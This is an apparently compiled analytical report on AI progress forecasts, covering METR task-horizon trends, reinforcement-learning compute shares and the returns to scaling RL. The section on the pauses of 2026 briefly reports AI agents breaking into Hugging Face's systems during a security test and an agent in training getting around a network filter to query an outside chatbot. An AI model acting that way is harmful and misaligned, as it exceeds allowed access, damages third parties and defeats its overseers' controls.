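For most tasks, METR sets the human time at the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It also checks suspicious runs by the models for cheating before it fits the success curve described earlier. That curve gives an 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon, h. With natural logarithms, σ(1.39) is about 0.8, so

80% horizon = h × e^(−1.39/β)

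If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β stays about the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same pace, and METR finds that their trends are very similar.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's odds on any one task may be far from even. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

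In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, for which it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). The table below gives some of those estimates, along with the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May.

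| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
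| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

GPT-5's value here is higher than the one Greenblatt had because METR changed the tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current values differ somewhat from the January ones.

### Which trend

Forecasters who expect the trend to continue can mean very different things, because METR has published several doubling times.

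| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | old or new | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days (about 4 months) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17-fold |

The long series barely changed in January because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates. The doubling times since 2023 and 2024 fell by about a fifth, mostly because of the new tasks. On those tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new task set better overall but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different trend.

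The choice of doubling time changes a one-year forecast nearly fivefold. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the projected horizon for November 2026 is about 19 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 37 hours with 131 days, and 93 hours with 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Greenblatt treats the faster stretch as normal variation, while the post attributes it to a one-time gain from RL.

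### Why the chart stops at 16 hours

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them and estimated the length of the rest. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, very different curves fit the results about equally well, so the upper limit on its horizon is little more than a guess. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and since May METR's chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

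On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

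### Objections to relying on the trend

One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that METR's trend line is noisy, covers only about two years without the early GPT models, and does not measure what people most care about. The commenter still called it the best empirical evidence available on the pace of AI.

Noise in the human times affects the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew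 or shrank with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which raises a different doubt. GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024 (at about 5 minutes) were both in that range, so both of the faster doubling times include some easy progress. But the horizon also grew from 1 hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days, and that growth was entirely above the easy range. This comparison rests on two models with wide intervals, but it suggests that the easy range does not explain the whole acceleration.

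A more serious complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program scores them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard for software people rely on. METR concedes much of this, and says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. These objections show that METR's horizons exaggerate what models can do in a real job, but they undermine the trend only if progress on real work is also slower. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but grow at about the same rate.

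The evidence from real research work is mixed. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

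OpenAI's figures appear to support the trend much better at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Because agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's original trend. The comparison is rough because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, it is consistent with Naam's result if agents are improving on long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

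### How the forecast has fared

Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon, Greenblatt's pace of one doubling every 5.8 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, closer to the 10 hours that a four-month doubling time gives. The estimate's interval includes both 7 and 10 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview's result soon afterward was also above Greenblatt's pace.

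Naam relays an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models available later in 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, so it is not a new measurement. If this is right, task length would have to double only two or three more times to reach a working month, and a doubling about every nine months would be enough to meet Greenblatt's date of September 2028.

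Greenblatt's expectation of steady progress has done less well. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

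This does not show that the people Greenblatt was answering were right to expect the jump to come from better environments. Greenblatt had said that progress could become faster than exponential if AI did AI research, though he thought full automation of that research was unlikely within three years if progress stayed on trend. The acceleration itself is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the change came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. If they are right, Anthropic's faster progress would depend on continued growth in those inputs, just as Greenblatt's trend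 does.

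## How much compute reinforcement learning takes now, and whether its growth has slowed

Leading AI companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on RL. The public evidence consists of disclosures, mostly by smaller developers, and outside estimates. These figures range from under 0.01% to more than 100% of pretraining compute. This evidence is not enough to tell whether RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute at OpenAI or Anthropic. But RL compute has almost certainly stopped growing at its early pace, because OpenAI does not have enough chips to sustain it.

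### Published figures and estimates

Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training is all training after pretraining, including RL and other steps such as fine-tuning on worked examples.

Cursor has made the clearest claim to have passed parity between RL and pretraining compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company scaled RL 20-fold over its previous model, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says 85% of that model's compute went to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is Kimi's pretraining, Cursor added 5.7 times as much compute as the base model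 had taken. But some of the added compute went to continued pretraining on code. If that counts as pretraining, RL took more compute than pretraining only if it took more than half of the total.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports a bigger increase in compute but doesn't say what share went to reinforcement learning. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that better infrastructure gave them "two orders of magnitude more compute" than they had for SWE-1.5, which used the same pretrained model. They were training on thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips, and the run was still going when they wrote.

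Other developers use much less compute for RL. SemiAnalysis believes Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was under 5% of its pretraining compute at launch, and was still small compared with rivals' for Gemini 3. It estimates that the share for Alibaba's Qwen models is also about 5%. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of its two newest models and $0.9 million for the smaller, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

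| Model | Date | RL compute, or share of pretraining | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% | Epoch AI | estimated |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Epoch AI, from an OpenAI chart | disclosed, but the chart does not specify RL |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | by May 2025 | about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% | Epoch AI | calculated from disclosed chip-hours |
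| Phi-4-reasoning | by May 2025 | under 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% | Epoch AI | calculated from disclosed training steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | under 5%, all post-training | SemiAnalysis | estimated |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | no RL figure; about $500 million for all training | Epoch AI | estimated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10–200% | Epoch AI | estimated |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | about 5%, all post-training | SemiAnalysis | estimated |
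| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100%, all post-training | Cursor | disclosed |
| SWE-1.6 | March 2026 | about 100 times SWE-1.5 | Baronio and colleagues | disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of all compute, with continued pretraining | Cursor | disclosed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | $2.6 million, perhaps 0.4–16% | *MiMo-V2.6* | cost disclosed, share calculated below |

A model's performance is a poor guide to its place in this table, so an outsider can't infer from a strong score that a company has scaled up RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, although its RL share was below 1%. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Xiaomi reports 71.9 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

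### From tokens to FLOP

Most of the estimates rest on a short calculation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out. Let N be the number of active weights (those the model uses for any one token) and T the total number of tokens in the attempts. Generating the attempts takes about 2NT FLOP, and updating the model on them takes about 6NT, the same as pretraining on that many tokens. RL therefore takes about 8NT in total, or 10NT if the developer also runs a fixed reference copy of the model over every attempt for comparison.

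For DeepSeek-R1, T is about two trillion tokens. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the base model about 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. That makes

RL = 8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

pretraining = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL compute share = 5.9 × 10²³ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 18%

This figure is close to Epoch AI's 20%, and would be about 23% with a reference copy. The token count of two trillion is the least certain input because it is also an estimate. If R1 generated half as many tokens, the share would be 9%.

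The same method gives an estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a much newer model with 42 billion active weights. Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each RL step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a timeline of 30 steps, which would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4–0.5% of pretraining compute. A longer run would raise this share in proportion.

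The $2.6 million provides a second way to estimate the compute. If Xiaomi rented H800 chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour and used between 1% and 20% of their peak speed, that money would have bought between 3 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.4–16% of pretraining compute. The range is wide because nobody outside Xiaomi knows how efficiently its chips ran, but even the highest estimate is well below the compute used for pretraining.

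Both methods have gaps. The token formula leaves out the extra compute that attention needs on long texts, so it underestimates the compute for RL on long episodes. It also leaves out any separate model that grades the attempts, and at Xiaomi grading made up 12.7% of the RL cost.

### Why the shares are hard to compare

A stage's share of compute depends on whether the developer counts FLOP, chip-hours or dollars. By the formula, generating attempts takes a quarter of the FLOP in RL and updating the model takes three quarters. At Xiaomi the two cost almost the same, 43.8% and 43.5% of the total, so a FLOP of generation cost about three times as much as a FLOP of updating. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a small Italian model, reports both chip-hours and FLOP. Post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours (1.6%) but only 0.6% of the FLOP, because the chips ran at well below 10% of their peak speed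 during this stage.

Chip efficiency also affects compute estimates based on chip-hours. Epoch AI calculated Llama-Nemotron Ultra's compute from 140,000 chip-hours, assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. At the 5–20% that Epoch AI later assumed for RL, the same chip-hours would give a sixth to two thirds as much compute. The appendix to that later work gives a lower range of 1–10%.

Training steps are no better as a unit. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a 200-step RL run with 1,024 attempts per step, and notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of RL steps. Xiaomi's steps each contain about 25,000 attempts, so the 200-step run had about as many attempts as eight of Xiaomi's steps. A run of thousands of steps could therefore be large or fairly small.

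Developers also discard some attempts. Xiaomi, for example, drops tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so its model generates more tokens than it learns from. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two separately, at 2N FLOP for each token generated and 6N for each token learned from. In Du and colleagues' pool of coding tasks, every attempt passed or every attempt failed on 86% of the tasks. A developer who trained on such a pool without screening it first would have to generate about seven tokens for each one it kept, which would raise the compute per kept token from 8N to about 20N. An estimate based only on the number of tokens used for updates would be too low by more than half.

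Synthetic data makes it unclear whose compute to count. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on output from o3-mini, before either company began RL. The tiny RL shares for these models therefore leave out the RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done. The same problem can arise within one company. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, applies RL to each, and then trains one final model to imitate them all. The final model may have had little RL itself, even though its abilities come from the large amount of RL applied to the specialists.

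Published totals usually omit failed and experimental runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the RL run behind the released model, out of about 53,000, and excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. The omitted runs can be large. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro for at least 20 RL steps with a setting that badly unbalanced the load across parts of the network, then used a different setting for the main run. At the same batch size, those 20 steps would have used two thirds as much compute as the 30 steps on Xiaomi's timeline.

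The amount of pretraining compute can be just as unclear. Cursor's announcement doesn't name the pretrained model behind Composer 1.5, so its RL compute might be above 100% of pretraining compute because RL used a lot or because pretraining used little. Several models can also share one pretraining run, as SemiAnalysis believes o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series did. OpenAI would have done that run only once, so its total RL compute across those models could exceed the pretraining compute even if no single model's did.

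### Whether parity arrived by 2026

The earlier calculation from Josh You's inputs implied that RL compute would catch up with pretraining compute between September 2025 and April 2026. Composer 1.5 was released within that window, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 includes parity. A company could therefore reach parity on schedule, at least if it built on a model someone else had pretrained.

Josh You's forecast was harder to meet, because it required RL to match the largest training runs anywhere. Composer 2.5 probably didn't come close. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, roughly what Xiaomi and DeepSeek used for their latest large models, pretraining took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's additions took about 3 × 10²⁵. The largest runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell even further short. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could have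 met the forecast, and the estimates for their models are too rough to show whether they did.

Whether growth has slowed is easier to answer, because the early pace soon leads to impossible numbers. Suppose o1 used as much RL compute as R1, which makes o3's figure 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With tenfold growth every four months, OpenAI would have needed this much for a single model 18 months after o3, in October 2026:

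6 × 10²⁴ × 10^(18/4) ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If OpenAI had used every chip for RL for a whole year, at 20% of peak speed, it would have got

1.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP

That is a twentieth of what the early pace requires. Even four times as many chips, with none left over for customers, would fall well short. The early pace could have lasted only if o1 used about a tenth as much RL compute as R1 and growth was at the slow end, tenfold every five months. This combination is unlikely, because Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably a larger model than R1, which would mean it needed more compute for each token of RL.

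So growth has very probably slowed, as Josh You predicted, but this calculation can't show when it slowed or that parity was the cause. Smaller companies were still increasing their reinforcement learning compute very quickly in early 2026, with 20-fold and 100-fold increases at Cursor and Cognition. They had started from a much lower level and reached the stage of rapid growth later.

### How fast the total can grow

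Once RL is a large part of training compute, its growth depends on how fast the total grows. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, a little faster than Josh You's estimate of fourfold. But most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model because it lacked the time and experimental results to do the same with a larger one. Epoch AI expected the next generation to return to larger runs.

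A company could also move compute from experiments to the final RL run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the company never released. Using stock-market filings, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

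RL compute could therefore grow by more than the twofold gain from giving up pretraining. A company like OpenAI in 2024 could raise it about 20-fold by also moving all of its experiment compute to RL. But the company could then run no experiments to find out which tasks and rewards work. If RL compute kept growing at its early pace, even this extreme step would delay the slowdown by only about five months.

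The next limit is the number of chips. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, cites Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. RL needs about twice the chip time for the same number of FLOP, so an RL run of that size would have used most of OpenAI's chips or taken twice as long.

OpenAI's supply of compute has grown quickly since then. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Power use roughly tripled each year, and compute grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, power use would grow 2.5-fold a year, and compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year if efficiency keeps improving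 at the same rate.

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole because most of the world's AI chips belong to others. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

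Money would then become the tightest constraint. Industry spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have used up the spare supply, growing compute fourfold a year would require that spending to more than double every year. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Fourfold growth a year from 2026 to 2030 would multiply compute by 256, and threefold growth would multiply it by 81. Either would allow far more RL than companies do now, but not another thousandfold increase.

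### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their RL for safety reasons, whereas compute forecasts assume that a company will use the chips it has. OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

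Those pauses were too short to matter much for long-range forecasts. When compute is growing fourfold a year, a two-week delay leaves a company with about 5% less compute than it would otherwise have had. OpenAI also moved most of the processors it had taken off Astra-class RL to other models.

A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), said it would also pause all other tool-using training of its most capable models. That covers most RL on agents. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI had not announced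 a restart by early October.

A three-month pause would put RL on those models about 30% below a fourfold growth path. OpenAI might recover quickly, because new chips would keep arriving during the pause and it could restart with a larger run. The pauses could have a more lasting effect if each big run had to pass safety checks first, since the time between runs would then depend on the checks as well as the supply of chips. Forecasters have little basis for estimating how much delay the checks would add.

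### What disclosure would settle the matter

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists the indicators in use for judging how open developers are about training. A company could satisfy the compute indicator by reporting a total across all stages, to one significant figure, without revealing whether RL took 2% or 60% of it.

*Thomson* (2026) comes closer to what forecasters need. Its developers followed the EU's guidelines for measuring compute under the AI Act and published chip-hours and chip utilisation for each stage. They also counted the 32 chips that ran a grading model throughout each RL stage. They estimated the larger model's chip utilisation from the smaller model's training, which leaves some uncertainty. For the first RL stage, the estimate was 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points.

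Outsiders could calculate the RL share of a leading model's compute if its developer disclosed the FLOP spent on pretraining, on generating attempts during RL and on updating the model. The developer would also have to name the base model and any teacher models, and list discarded RL runs separately. Measuring growth would require less information. OpenAI revealed a tenfold increase in RL compute with one unlabelled chart comparing o1 and o3. A similar chart for two flagship models released a year apart would show whether RL compute had grown about fourfold, as the convergence argument predicts, or far more.

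## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

A company's RL compute alone is not enough to predict how much its models will improve. In published results, each tenfold increase in RL compute at first raises test scores by a roughly constant amount. Scores then level off unless the developer also changes the tasks, the model or the method. Researchers disagree about how large the gains are and how soon scores level off. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding problems, with much less from agents.

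### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and held 1,000 problems back. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at the held-back problems that were correct. It followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M / C)^B)

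R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around the midpoint.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours and the exponent 1.70. The share of the total gain that the model has made at each point is therefore:

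2,000 GPU-hours: 1 ÷ (1 + 5.45^1.7) ≈ 5%

20,000 GPU-hours: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.545^1.7) ≈ 74%

100,000 GPU-hours: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.109^1.7) ≈ 97.7%

1,000,000 GPU-hours: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.0109^1.7) ≈ 99.95%

Increasing this run from 2,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours achieves more than two thirds of its total possible gain in pass rate. An increase from 100,000 to a million would take 50 times as many additional hours and raise the pass rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

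Early training predicted the end of the run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and the second half of the run closely followed it. A fit to the whole run put the ceiling at 65.5%, within the two-point margin they had estimated from repeated runs. But the test was easier than it sounds, because by the formula the model had already made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, so the forecast covered only about the next 5%. A second test, on a larger model, extended the forecast nearly threefold, but it also began after the model had made about 90% of its gain. These results show that a developer can predict how a run will end once it has started to slow down, but not that anyone can forecast the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute.

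### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling in this formula holds for one model and one set of training problems. Changing the recipe can raise it. In an early experiment, Khatri and colleagues calculated the last layer of the model at higher numerical precision, and the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. They combined the choices that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Among other things, it ignores problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and retires a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. They then varied the scale of the training:

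| ScaleRL run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batch | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer attempts raised the performance ceiling, but reaching the midpoint took more than four times as much compute, so they would look like a mistake in a short trial. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that a company with a stalled run may do better to restart from a stronger model than to continue.

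All these runs trained on the same pool of problems many times. Barnett and colleagues assume a growing supply of new and varied tasks, so a plateau on a fixed pool is not evidence against their forecast.

It is also hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the saturating curve with a log-linear one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some code. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. By step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run had stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run had levelled off. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

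Meta reports that the performance of its 2026 model Muse Spark grew log-linearly with reinforcement learning compute, but it measured this on the training data. The result is compatible with performance levelling off at higher compute, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

### Ord's exchange rate

Epoch AI is wary of the much lower estimate of the returns in Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which a model uses to work out its answers after training. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, scores rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference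 compute.

Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by N gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by the square root of N.

The 10,000-fold figure depends on how one reads the charts. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points a step, and at that rate a gain of 60 points takes about 3.6 steps, or a 4,300-fold increase. Ord also checked his rule against other results. OpenAI's later chart shows o1 and o3 climbing from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps, which fits the rule. o3 also matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which fits because the square root of 10 is a little over three. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens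 on two other tests, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord infers from the pattern itself.

Ord thinks returns this poor were acceptable only while RL was a small part of the training budget. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. He expected scaling RL another 10 or 100 times to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would be expensive.

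He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. This figure is much less well supported because it combines his exchange rate with rough estimates of how inference compares with training, one of which comes from a study of board games.

### The gain from longer reasoning

Ord had earlier tried to separate what RL adds directly from what it adds by letting a model think for longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used a trend line to estimate what it would score at the older model's answer length, with no extra thinking. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain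 from RL itself, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, RL itself added 6 percentage points. Reasoning that was up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On a set of difficult science questions, RL added 9 points and longer reasoning added 15. On a mock version of AIME, RL added 4 and longer reasoning added 45.

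Ord accepts that the 28 points also depend on RL, which taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. The difference is that Anthropic used the computation for the 6 points once, during training, whereas the 28 points require extra computation every time someone asks a question.

For some tasks, no amount of thinking time can replace training. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most of the mathematics tests, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once. On those tests, RL mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. An exchange rate taken from AIME would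 miss gains like those on BoxNet, which matter most for forecasts of agents that do work no current model can do.

### How much of the argument survives

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data were too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure, because the slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord did find a version with relative numbers. Epoch AI also noted that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the ScaleRL curve was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, the older method. If OpenAI has doubled its own slope since o3, the gain that took 10,000 times more RL compute now takes 100 times more, the same increase that inference needs. The experiments show that the slope can change, but they were far smaller than OpenAI's runs, so we can't infer OpenAI's current slope from them.

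Epoch AI's other objection is that long reasoning will get cheaper, since by its rough estimate the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At that pace, a result that now needs 100 times more inference than an ordinary answer would cost what an ordinary answer costs today after a little under three years, or after two years at tenfold a year.

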